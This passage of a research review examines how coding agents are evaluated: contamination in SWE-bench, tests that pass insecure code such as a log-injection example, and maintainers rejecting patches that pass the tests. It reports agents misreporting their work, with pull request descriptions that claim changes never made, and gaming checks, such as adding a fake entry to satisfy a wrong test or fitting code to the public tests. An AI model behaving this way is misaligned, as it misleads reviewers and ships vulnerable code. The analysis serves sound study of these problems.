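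This left 174 of the 500 problems for the leading submission to SWE-bench Verified in October 2025, and its score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. But problems that would take a person one to four hours make up 14% of the remaining set, compared with 8% of the original. With the original mix of difficulty, the submission would score 77.6% on the remaining problems, 1.2 points below its score on all 500. The same correction for a submission that used GPT-5 reduces the loss from 7.4 points to 4.1.

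Wu and colleagues report that the relative loss on Verified shrank from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for models released in 2025. This is the best evidence that newer models depend less on answers in their training data. They also identified 61 uncontaminated problems that all ten leading submissions solved. Having a fix in its training data doesn't guarantee that a model can use it, since all ten submissions failed 30 contaminated problems, in 16 cases because the model looked for the bug in the wrong place.

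The method can miss contamination because it checks only finished files for fixes. Developers now also train on pull requests, which improve a model's editing but can contain the benchmark's official fixes. A problem counted as uncontaminated may therefore have been in the training data, in which case the true effect of memory would be larger than measured.

### Problems with unpublished solutions

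The strongest evidence for real skill comes from problems that nobody has solved in public. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to projects they knew well, along with solutions that they did not publish. Most requests apply to versions of the projects from August or September 2026. The median request has 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

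On these tasks, which allow partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. They earned full credit in 26.6% and 23.4% of attempts, respectively. The models probably do better on ordinary work, since Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found difficult. The fully successful attempts are direct evidence of generalisation, because nobody had published solutions that the models could have memorised.

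Results on DeepSWE support the same conclusion. Its 113 tasks are also original, and four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score between 71.4% and 72.3% on its current version. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared the text of successful solutions with the original human patches and found much less overlap than copying would produce. This check rules out only close copying, because a model could still remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

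In the spring of 2025, models did much worse on new issues than on those in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that the best agent solved 19.25% of its recent issues, while the best scores on Verified exceeded 60%. In a separate comparison, the best agent solved 22.96% of the issues from SWE-bench's own projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler. Familiarity may explain this smaller gap, but probably not the whole gap between 19% and 60%, because the newer issues may also have been harder.

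None of these results comes from code that was always private. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the projects in ExpertCrowd-SWE are public and that models have probably trained on them. Even the one codebase that belongs to the engineer who wrote the task is on GitHub. A model can therefore have learned a project's functions and conventions in training even when the problem is new. SWE-Bench Pro includes problems from commercial code, but both audits and the 2026 scores above cover only its public part.

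### Skill and memory in one score

Suppose that a model can solve a share $g$ of a benchmark's problems through general skill, and remembers enough to pass a share $m$. If memory is equally likely to cover problems that the model could and could not solve by itself, its score is

$$S = g + m(1-g)$$

A score of 68% could mean that the model solves 68% through skill and remembers nothing, that $g$ is 60% and $m$ is 20%, or that $g$ is 50% and $m$ is 36%. A benchmark of new problems makes $m$ close to zero, but it also changes $g$, because the new problems may be harder or easier. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same objection to comparing scores on old and new benchmarks. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model, one with the benchmark's projects and one without, and test both on the same problems. For a leading model, this would mean repeating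 most of a very expensive training run.

Skill and memory are less separate than even this formula implies. An agent may remember where Django keeps a method and then work out the repair itself. That memory is useful to people who work on Django. Mira would benefit less from such memory, because `shelf` is a small program that few people have copied. A model with a high score on SWE-bench Verified could well repair her function, but it would probably succeed less often in projects like hers than its score suggests.

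## What passing a test suite shows, and what generated tests leave out

Most of the scores discussed so far, and many of the rewards used in training, depend on tests. A model can therefore earn full credit for a program that an attacker can exploit, even on a problem it has never seen. Passing the tests also doesn't show whether a maintainer would accept the code.

### A finite suite and an unlimited attacker

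Let $f$ be a program whose test suite contains $n$ inputs, $x_1$ to $x_n$, with the expected results $y_1$ to $y_n$. The program passes if

$$f(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

A security property covers a much larger set of inputs. Let $A$ be the set of all inputs that an attacker can send, and let $S(x, f(x))$ mean that the program does nothing forbidden when it receives $x$. The program has the property only if

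$$S(x, f(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \in A$$

Passing a test suite proves that a program never does anything forbidden only if the suite includes every input the program may receive and checks every result for forbidden behaviour. No real suite does this. A program that accepts 100-character messages, for example, has about $10^{198}$ possible inputs, even if the messages use only the 95 printable ASCII characters.

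A program is vulnerable if even one input breaks a security property, so passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it is secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) therefore treats the share of programs that pass security tests as an upper bound on the share that are secure. *PRECEPT* (2026) calls code "secure" when it passes such tests, but explicitly limits its claims to the attacks in those tests.

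Functional correctness is also a claim about many inputs, but tests give better assurance of it. A program that fails on 1% of ordinary inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests drawn at random from ordinary use, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. This calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random. An attacker will deliberately send the one message in a billion that does harm, even though ordinary users may never send it.

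### A forged log entry

Suppose that `shelf` keeps a log of messages from readers, and that a model writes this function:

```python
def log_message(path: Path, reader: str, message: str) -> None:
    """Add a reader's message to the log."""
    with open(path, "a") as log:
        log.write(f"{reader} | {message}\n")
```

The `\n` stands for a line break, so each entry gets its own line. Asked for tests, a model might naturally write these:

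```python
def test_message(tmp_path):
    log = tmp_path / "log.txt"
    log_message(log, "ana", "Hello, World!")
    assert log.read_text() == "ana | Hello, World!\n"

def test_two_messages(tmp_path):
    log = tmp_path / "log.txt"
    log_message(log, "ana", "Lost card")
    log_message(log, "ben", "Damaged book")
    assert log.read_text() == "ana | Lost card\nben | Damaged book\n"

def test_empty_message(tmp_path):
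    log = tmp_path / "log.txt"
    log_message(log, "ana", "")
    assert log.read_text() == "ana | \n"
```

The function passes all three. Now Ana sends the message `Thanks!\nlibrarian | Waived all of ana's fines`. The log then contains two lines:

```
ana | Thanks!
librarian | Waived all of ana's fines
```

Anyone who reads the log will think the librarian wrote the second entry. This weakness is called log injection (CWE-117). The function can prevent it by replacing line breaks in the message with spaces before writing, and it should do the same for the reader's name if readers choose their own. The original and the safer version pass the same three tests, so the suite can't distinguish them.

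A tester writing functional tests had no reason to include a line break. The name, signature and docstring all describe storing a message, and the tests check that the function stores one, including the edge case of an empty message. A tester who thought of longer messages might require that a two-line message stay unchanged, but the unsafe version would pass that test and the safe one would fail it.

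Measures of test quality can also fail to reveal the gap. *Coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and the first test alone gives `log_message` full coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests found the bug.

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, describe a model making the same mistake on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks with functional and security tests for each. Its first program handled "Hello, World!" correctly but left line breaks and tabs in the message. Across four open models, 29.2% of the programs that passed the functional tests failed the security tests. Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, proposes this share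 as a measure of how far functional success misleads people about security:

$$\frac{\text{programs that work but are insecure}}{\text{programs that work}}$$

For the complete web applications in another benchmark, BaxBench, the share is around half, according to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026).

### When one model writes both the program and the tests

Models can write tests cheaply, so an obvious remedy is to ask for more of them. How much this helps depends on whether the tests have the same blind spots as the program:

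$$P(\text{undetected flaw}) = P(\text{flaw}) \times P(\text{no test for it} \mid \text{flaw})$$

Suppose a model fails to handle line breaks in 30% of the log functions it writes and leaves them out of 30% of its test suites. If these omissions were independent, 9% of the functions would have an undetected flaw. But both probably occur because nothing in the request suggests line breaks. If the tests omit line breaks whenever the code does, all the flawed functions pass, and 30% of the functions have an undetected flaw.

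An early method of choosing programs by generated tests relied on independence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used one model for both jobs:

1. Generate 100 programs for a problem and, separately, up to 500 tests.
2. Run every program on every test, and group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
3. Score each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and choose a program from the group with the highest score.

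With a version of Codex, the method raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8%. Generated tests clearly give useful information about whether a program works. But the method assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption sometimes fails. With a smaller Codex model, the method ranked a group of wrong programs above the correct ones on 53 of the 164 problems, mostly because the model had misinterpreted the problem description.

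Common security flaws violate the second assumption because the unsafe programs all behave alike. Suppose 90 of 100 log functions leave line breaks in and 10 remove them. If all 200 tests use ordinary messages, every function is in the same group and CodeT has a 10% chance of picking a safe one. Now suppose five tests contain a line break, and three require its removal while two require it to stay. The unsafe group scores $90 \times 197 = 17{,}730$ and the safe group scores $10 \times 198 = 1{,}980$. CodeT now always picks an unsafe function, although the safe functions pass more of the tests that contain a line break.

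*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard invalid tests. Such a filter could also discard a rare security test because most programs fail it.

Recent experiments confirm that errors carry over from code to tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models and had the models generate tests for them. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the models wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% when the models wrote them first. Seeing the code therefore makes the tests worse, but it can't explain why tests written first still missed three quarters of the faults. The rates would be higher for typical bugs, because the researchers selected faults that are hard to detect.

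*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives a Java example of how a bug gets into a test. A method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even when Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returned false for two copies of "abc" stored as different types, and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring false. When Zhao and colleagues had the model first describe what the method should do and then write tests from the description alone, more of the tests exposed bugs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also finds that working from a written specification helps, but not enough to make the tests reliable. Working from the docstring in the log example would probably not help at all, because it doesn't mention line breaks either.

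These experiments concern ordinary bugs. For vulnerabilities, the most direct evidence comes from Al Mamun and Uddin's system. It finds five CWE entries relevant to a task and has the model write one functional test and one security test before any code exists. If the program fails either test, the model tries to repair it. Al Mamun and Uddin had five models write five programs for each of the 119 tasks. They graded the programs with CWEval's own tests, which the models never saw.

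The repairs made with the generated tests mostly fixed function rather than security. They got 71 programs to pass both kinds of CWEval tests, but 66 of these had not worked before. The other five had worked but were insecure. The published success rates imply that three of the five models alone started with about 93 such working but insecure programs. The tests may have exposed more than five vulnerabilities, since a model could have failed to repair a flaw that a test exposed. The models had also read the CWE entries before writing the code, which probably prevented the easier flaws.

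Wrong tests also made some programs worse. In 11 cases, a program that had passed both kinds of CWEval tests no longer did after a repair. One generated test required a folder's own name to appear in a listing of its contents, so the model added a made-up entry to the listing.

Repeated attempts don't solve the problem if the model makes the same mistake each time. Al Mamun and Uddin also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of 48 of the tasks, telling it to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified. About 31 of the 240 programs failed the security tests, and 30 of these came from six tasks on which all five attempts were insecure.

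Giving the tests or the review to a separate agent might help, but not necessarily if the same model plays every role. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent systems, all using the older model GPT-4o mini, and confirmed 170 cases in which code passed the functional checks but was vulnerable. In one, the agent had to stop a program from passing a user's text to the operating system as a command. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests used only harmless text. Bai and colleagues conclude that reviewing agents did not stop the confirmed failures, but a flaw that a reviewer had caught would not have been counted among them, so the study can't show how many flaws reviewers prevent.

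Generated tests also miss problems other than malicious text. *SAFuzz* (2026) reports that tests from one popular generator failed to detect timeouts and excessive memory use, which attackers can exploit to make a service unavailable. On average, 21% of the tests for each problem were invalid.

### Network programs that pass every public test

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, tested 15 models on software whose security rules are public standards. Each model worked in the same coding agent and wrote four programs: a resolver that looks up internet addresses (DNS), a gateway that reassembles split messages, a forwarder for web requests (HTTP) and a firewall. There were three conditions:

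- no tests and no way to run the code;
- five to eight public functional tests, with up to three rounds of repair;
- the same tests plus a full security specification.

The researchers then attacked each finished program. To check the attacks, they wrote secure versions of the four programs and confirmed that each attack succeeded only when they switched off the matching defence.

The clearest failures came from Kimi-2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Networks split large messages into fragments, and an attacker can send fragments that overlap, so that different systems reconstruct different messages. A secure gateway discards any message with overlapping fragments. Given the public tests, Kimi-2.6 wrote three gateways that passed all of them, yet 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 attacks succeeded (two attacks on the third gateway gave no clear result). The programs sorted the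 fragments and joined them without checking for overlaps, even though the instructions included the rule to discard such messages. The tests checked that fragments were joined correctly, but not that any message was refused. With the security specification added, 0, 2 and 0 of 9 attacks succeeded.

Kimi-2.6 was an extreme case, since the median model's gateways resisted every attack in the same condition. Its result is still surprising, because without any tests, no more than 9% of the attacks succeeded against any model's gateways. Kimi-2.6 may have treated passing the public tests as the whole task once it had them, but this is a guess based on only three programs in each condition.

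MiniMax-2.5 also did worse with tests. The share of successful attacks on its HTTP forwarders rose from 25% without tests to 42% with them, then returned to 25% with the security specification. Li and colleagues suggest that repairs made to pass the tests introduced new weaknesses. This is possible, but the evidence is thin, because the rise is from 3 successful attacks out of 12 to 5, and the median model stayed at 0% throughout. All the programs passed the public tests when first submitted, so any such repairs must have been made before then.

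The DNS results show more broadly how tests can miss a defence. A resolver stores each answer for a period specified in the answer. An attacker who gets a false answer accepted wants it stored for as long as possible, so the security specification sets a maximum. The public tests check only that a stored answer expires on time, so a program can pass them without enforcing the maximum. Programs from seven models did this, even though the models had the specification.

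A second missing defence was in neither the specification nor the tests. A resolver can mix capital and small letters at random in each query and reject any answer that doesn't repeat them exactly. None of the 42 programs written with the original specification did this, although 13 of the 14 models that produced a resolver named the check when asked which checks a resolver needs. When Li and colleagues added a paragraph to the specification requiring it, the success rate of the attack it is meant to stop fell from 100% to 34%.

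### Security tests as specifications

If a written requirement helps, a security test might help more, since it is a requirement the model can run. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, using five models and 31 Python tasks from three security benchmarks. They split each task's functional and security tests into a visible set and a hidden set. The hidden security tests use other forms of attack, so a program can't pass them just by blocking the visible inputs.

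In the first experiment, the models saw all the visible tests before writing any code. On average, the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests rose by 19.3 points. The effect varied a great deal, with improvements in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and losses in two:

| Model and benchmark | Requirement only | With visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, CWEval | 22.2% | 73.3% |
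| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SALLM | 52.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SALLM | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CodeGuard+ | 89.1% | 81.8% |

In the third row, more programs worked, but the share that passed the hidden security tests fell from 74.5% to 56.4%. A small model may fit its code to the examples in the tests and leave out the rest of the requirement.

In the second experiment, models received the results of failed tests and could revise their programs up to twice. This is a cleaner comparison because both conditions start from the same 465 programs, of which 252 failed at least one visible test. When the feedback put security failures first, 80 programs went from failing the hidden tests to passing them all, and none went from passing to failing. Eight programs stopped working, but the combined score didn't show this because they were already insecure. When given unsorted error messages,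 models repaired 83 programs, but three that had passed all the hidden tests no longer did, and 15 stopped working.

Feedback can't help when every visible test passes. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed a hidden one. The highest rate was for models that had seen the tests in advance. In one combination, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the models received no feedback, yet 18.2% failed the hidden tests. Similarly, if the visible test for `log_message` uses `\n`, a model might remove only that character. An attacker could then use the carriage return, `\r`, which Python also treats as a line break when it reads a text file.

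The size of these effects is uncertain because the 2,705 runs covered only 31 tasks, and no difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 80 repairs are still good evidence that security tests can help a model fix the flaws they expose.

### What rewards based on tests select for

*Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes an agent that was trained by reinforcement learning with the test suite as its only reward and solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified. That score doesn't measure whether the training made the agent's patches more or less secure.

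Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 if it passes every functional test and 0 otherwise. The safe and unsafe versions of `log_message` both receive 1, so the reward doesn't favor either. Training makes failing programs less likely, but roughly preserves the proportion of safe to unsafe programs among those that pass. If 80% of a model's working log functions were unsafe before this training, about 80% would be unsafe afterwards. Patterns learned from public code can therefore persist even when training greatly improves a model's test scores.

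Scoring by functional tests can also favour unsafe code, because adding a defence can introduce errors. In a task from Al Mamun and Uddin, a function stores values for the headers of a web page, and line breaks in these values are dangerous. When Qwen3-Coder-30B received descriptions of possible weaknesses, it blocked line breaks, but in four of five attempts it also rejected valid lists of languages. Those programs were secure but failed the functional tests, so they would have received no credit.

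Suppose that 5% of safe programs fail in this way and that unsafe ones never do. If each round of training makes the model reproduce its passing programs in proportion, the odds of an unsafe program grow by a factor of $1/0.95$ per round and nearly triple after 20 rounds. This is a prediction from the reward, and none of these studies trained a model to test it. Kimi-2.6 and MiniMax-2.5 received tests while they worked, which is different from being trained with them.

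### Whether better tests would be enough

One reply is that the problem is the tests, and developers should add security tests to the suites they use for training and grading. The reward would then favour the safe version of `log_message`, and the results of Liang, Gan and colleagues suggest that models would benefit.

Good security tests are hard to write, however. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports that many tests in an existing collection only searched the program's text for a keyword or an error message, so a model could pass them by adding a comment. For the new benchmark, an agent wrote sets of tests that attack the running program. To be accepted, a set needed a security test that failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the repaired one. The sets for 215 of 226 vulnerabilities met this standard, and experts then extended those whose attacks were too narrow. *AuraForge*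 (2026) describes a similar check for tests used in training and drops any task for which its agent can't write a valid test.

Both methods start from a known vulnerability and its official fix. A new function has neither, so someone must first think of the attack, and this is the step that fails in the log example. Once an agent knows what to look for, it can write a test, run it and revise it until the test triggers the vulnerability, as in *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026).

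A tester can cover more cases by checking a general property instead of particular attacks. For `log_message`, the property is that each call adds exactly one line to the log. A *fuzzer*, a tool that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, could check this on millions of messages and would soon try one with a line break. But it would still check only a finite number of inputs, and someone would have to think of the property.

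For some properties, a programmer can choose a design that covers every input at once. The last line of `log_message` could store each entry in the JSON data format:

```python
        log.write(json.dumps([reader, message]) + "\n")
```

The function `json.dumps` turns every line break in a string into a backslash followed by the letter n, so no message can start a new line in the file. Because the function does this to every string, the guarantee also covers messages nobody tested. Yet the version that uses `json.dumps` fails all three original tests because they require the old format, so a model rewarded for passing those tests would learn to avoid this version.

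## Whether code that passes its tests is code a maintainer would accept

A maintainer might refuse the safer log format too, for instance because another program reads the old one. Maintainers check that a change works, but they also judge its *maintainability*, meaning how easily people can understand and change the program later. Reviewers ask contributors to keep changes small, reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions, include tests and describe the change accurately.

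Suppose an agent has to print fines on `shelf`'s receipts and writes this:

```python
def receipt_line(title: str, cents: int) -> str:
    return f"{title}: ${cents / 100:.2f}"
```

The function works, but it bypasses `format_price`, the helper `shelf` already has for turning cents into text. If Mira later switches `format_price` to euros, the receipts will still show dollars. Bypassing `LOG_WARNING()` in the FrontierCode task is the same fault.

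### What a contributor can find in the repository

The agent could have found `format_price` by searching the project. Other things that reviewers expect are harder to look up:

| What reviewers ask for | Visible in the repository | Often only in discussion or custom |
|---|---|---|
| A small change | The size of earlier commits | How much tidying the maintainer welcomes |
| Reuse of existing code | The helpers, for anyone who searches | Which of two similar helpers people prefer |
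| The project's conventions | Formatter settings, contributor guides, nearby code | Habits that nobody has written down |
| Tests | Existing tests and automatic checks | How many tests are enough |
| An accurate description | The diff to compare it with | The reason for choosing this solution |

In an example from *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), an agent edited a project's documentation, and a reviewer asked for more emphasis on the function `async_evaluate_dataframe` because it was "the more common pattern". The function was in a file the agent hadn't touched. The agent could have found it, but to learn which version people preferred, it would have had to compare how often they used each one.

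Farrag used a program to search 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing code outside the change, and found them in 6.5% of the comments. The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many references. Such comments were more common in larger projects, with 35% higher odds for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Farrag found a similar pattern for human pull requests, so human contributors need these pointers too.

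Some requirements exist only in a discussion. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a problem whose test requires a warning with an exact wording. The contributors had settled on that wording in a pull request discussion that the agent couldn't see.

### Reviews of patches that passed the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small initial comparison of tests and human review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the human contributors' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and considered none ready to merge. All four passing pull requests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and one did not correctly make the requested change.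 The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, while the original contributors had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue.

One issue called for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji made of several characters. The human version counts the visible characters with `numGraphemeClusters`, a function already in the library. The agent wrote a new function, `findAllBreaks`, to count them. It also checked the type of every argument, which the human version does not.

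METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger test with real maintainers. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches from five models, and most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them. Because reviewers disagree this much, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The share of issues on which a model passed the tests was on average 34.9 points higher than the share on which maintainers would merge its patch, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. These two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

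| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| People | 100% | 68% | 100% |

METR says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the issue, so some rejections were for faults that the tests missed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

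The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject valid solutions, but the assumption probably matters little, because maintainers who checked 31 failing patches for 27 issues found a valid one for only one issue. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Judging by the 2025 reviews, the models would have done worse under the projects' normal rules.

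All five models are now old. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierCode score isn't comparable with METR's results, but it shows that newer models can often meet maintainers' requirements on difficult tasks.

### How agents' pull requests differ from people's

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025.

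| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of closed pull requests merged | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| Median number of commits | 1 | 2 |
| Median number of files changed | 3 | 4 |
| Median number of lines changed | 90 | 88 |
| New functions and classes later removed | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| Median time until removal | 3 days | 34 days |

The agents' changes were about as long as people's but touched fewer files, partly because agents wrote more documentation and tests while people did more work on build settings.

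Pham and Ghaleb also scored how closely descriptions matched changes, with 1 as a perfect match. Agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68), but their summaries of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). The first comparison may be biased towards agents, because the scoring compared each message with one that another model had written from the diff.

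Neither score measures whether a description is true. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, for example by checking whether a pull request that mentions tests changes any test files. They found bad mismatches in 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also read 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, and the most common fault was claiming changes that the agent had not made, which occurred in 45.4% of them. Maintainers merged 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Some of the mismatched ones were probably unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and work-in-progress labels. They had no human pull requests for comparison.

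Merge rates for agents' pull requests depend heavily on the repository. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 112,000 pull requests from all kinds of public repositories in the summer of 2025. Users merged a larger share of pull requests from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent than of human ones, and a smaller share of those from Copilot and Devin. But about 75% of the Codex pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of the human ones, and the median time to merge a Codex pull request was half a minute. Many of these merges probably involved no review on GitHub, although some users may have read the code before opening the pull request. In popular repositories, Copilot's pull requests waited about as long as human ones, but Copilot's merge rate was about 27 percentage points lower.

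A merged change can also come with tests that check very little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' changes meant to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 merged changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Functional tests should pass on both versions, but they can't show that the program became faster. Only 18 of 30 merged changes produced the intended gain.

### Duplication and later repair

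In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 617 pull requests to one Python project, crewAI, for new functions that repeat existing ones, as `receipt_line` repeats `format_price`. For each pull request, they used a code model to find the new function most similar in meaning to an existing one. The average similarity was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. This suggests that agents duplicated more code in that project, but a pull request that adds many functions has more chances of a close match, and the score doesn't correct for this.

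Across a larger set of Python projects, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers expressed less anger and disgust about agents' pull requests than about people's. They conclude that reviewers overlook the duplicated code, which then builds up as "silent technical debt". This conclusion is a prediction, because a comment's tone doesn't show what the reviewer noticed, and the researchers did not track the duplicated code over time.

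Studies that did follow agents' code disagree about how long it lasts. Popescu and colleagues found that agents' code changed slightly more than human code in the three weeks after a commit. One of their measures was the share of commits in which every added line survived, which is less likely for large changes. If each line had an independent 0.5% chance of being edited, a change of 60 lines (the human median) would survive intact 74% of the time, and one of 376 lines (the Claude Code median) only 15%. Size can't fully explain the difference, because Codex's changes were about as small as people's but still survived intact less often than people's did.

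In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared agents' and people's code within the same 215 projects and followed the merged code until the end of 2025. Developers changed agents' lines at a rate 17% lower than human lines when each pull request counted equally, but chance could explain the difference when each line counted equally. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the later changes to agents' code and 32.5% of those to human code. This study provides the better comparison because it covers months instead of weeks and compares code within the same projects. It gives no sign that merged agent code needs repair sooner than human code, although it can't show how much work reviewers did before merging.

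Pham and Ghaleb found that later pull requests modified 14.4% of the new files created by agents but only 3.4% of those created by people. Rahman and colleagues found later changes to more than 80% of the files they followed, whoever had written the original change. Pham and Ghaleb's method may therefore have missed most later edits, which casts doubt on their finding.

### Missing context or missing skill

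METR's test gave each model one attempt with no feedback and compared the results with finished human patches that projects had already accepted. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the models had no chance to, so METR does not conclude that models are unable to satisfy maintainers.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, also found that a refusal is often weak evidence about an agent's skill. They read 353 refused pull requests by agents. Of these, 35.7% had a clear technical failure, 31.2% had closed for reasons such as inactivity or a duplicate submission, and 33.1% showed no reason. Reviewers had helped with 15.4% of the merged pull requests in the study, commonly by adding tests, correcting the settings of automatic checks or enforcing local conventions.

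Missing context is a weak excuse for an agent when the information it needed is in the repository. METR's staff read all 18 issues in the 2025 study and judged that none required private knowledge. The agent that wrote `findAllBreaks` had access to the library's own counting function. A human newcomer would also have had to search for that function, and knowing when to search is part of programming well.

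Many projects now include instruction files for agents, which should help if missing context is the main problem. But Farrag cites one study in which such files barely changed benchmark scores, and another in which merge rates rose in some projects and fell in others. The first result may understate the files' benefit, since passing a benchmark's tests seldom depends on following a project's conventions.

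A fair test would give an agent and a human newcomer the same issue, contributor guide, past discussions and automatic checks. Both would submit a first draft, then get the same number of review rounds from maintainers who don't know which is which. OpenAI points out that contributors often wrote their issues and pull requests expecting long exchanges like these. If the agent caught up once maintainers told it about an unwritten rule, the problem was missing context, but if it kept duplicating helpers it could have found, the problem was a lack of skill.

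### Agents' code as training data

Developers may train the next models on the code that maintainers merge into public repositories. Popescu and colleagues cite an estimate that agents already write about 10% of public pull requests on GitHub.

In *AgentPack*, Zi, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million code changes from April to October 2025 that were written with Claude Code, Codex or Cursor's agent. The median description is 383 characters long and the median change is 81 lines, compared with 43 characters and 4 lines in the OctoPack project's filtered human commits.

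Zi and colleagues trained four small models on about 119,000 of the Python changes and tested them on repairing the faulty HumanEval functions from OctoPack. They compared the results with training on an older set of human commits:

| Further training | DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 39% | 24% | 34% |
| Human commits | 20% | 45% | 28% | 33% |
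| AgentPack | 32% | 50% | 36% | 34% |

Three of the four models improved, so models can learn editing from agents' changes. Whether they learn it better from agents' changes than from human ones is less clear, because the human set had only about 44,000 commits and AgentPack's advantage for the same three models on a second benchmark was only 1 to 3 points. Both benchmarks use functional tests, so neither measures whether the models learned to write maintainable code.

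Zi and colleagues treat possible human review as an indirect sign of quality, but this was a weak filter in 2025. They collected Codex pull requests as soon as they were opened, whether or not they were later merged. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% early in its study period to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of 14%. Newer collections may therefore contain more changes that a person has checked.

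The feared result is that models learn bad habits from earlier models and pass them on. Suppose that people duplicate existing code in a share $h$ of their changes, and that agents write a share $a$ of the training data. If each new model copies the duplication rate of its training data and adds $b$ of its own, the rate $d$ changes from one generation to the next as

$$d_{t+1} = (1-a)\,h + a\,d_t + b$$

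and settles at $h + b/(1-a)$. With $h = 10\%$ and $b = 5$ points, the rate would be 15% if agents wrote none of the training data, 15.6% if they wrote a tenth of it and 35% if they wrote four fifths. Feedback would thus add little at today's estimated share of pull requests but a great deal if agents came to write most public code.

None of these studies measured such a cycle. Doing so would require training several generations of models on each other's output. The calculation also assumes that nobody filters the data. Keeping only merged changes would leave in the duplicates that reviewers accepted, but developers could search each change for copies of existing functions, as Huang and colleagues did, before training on it.

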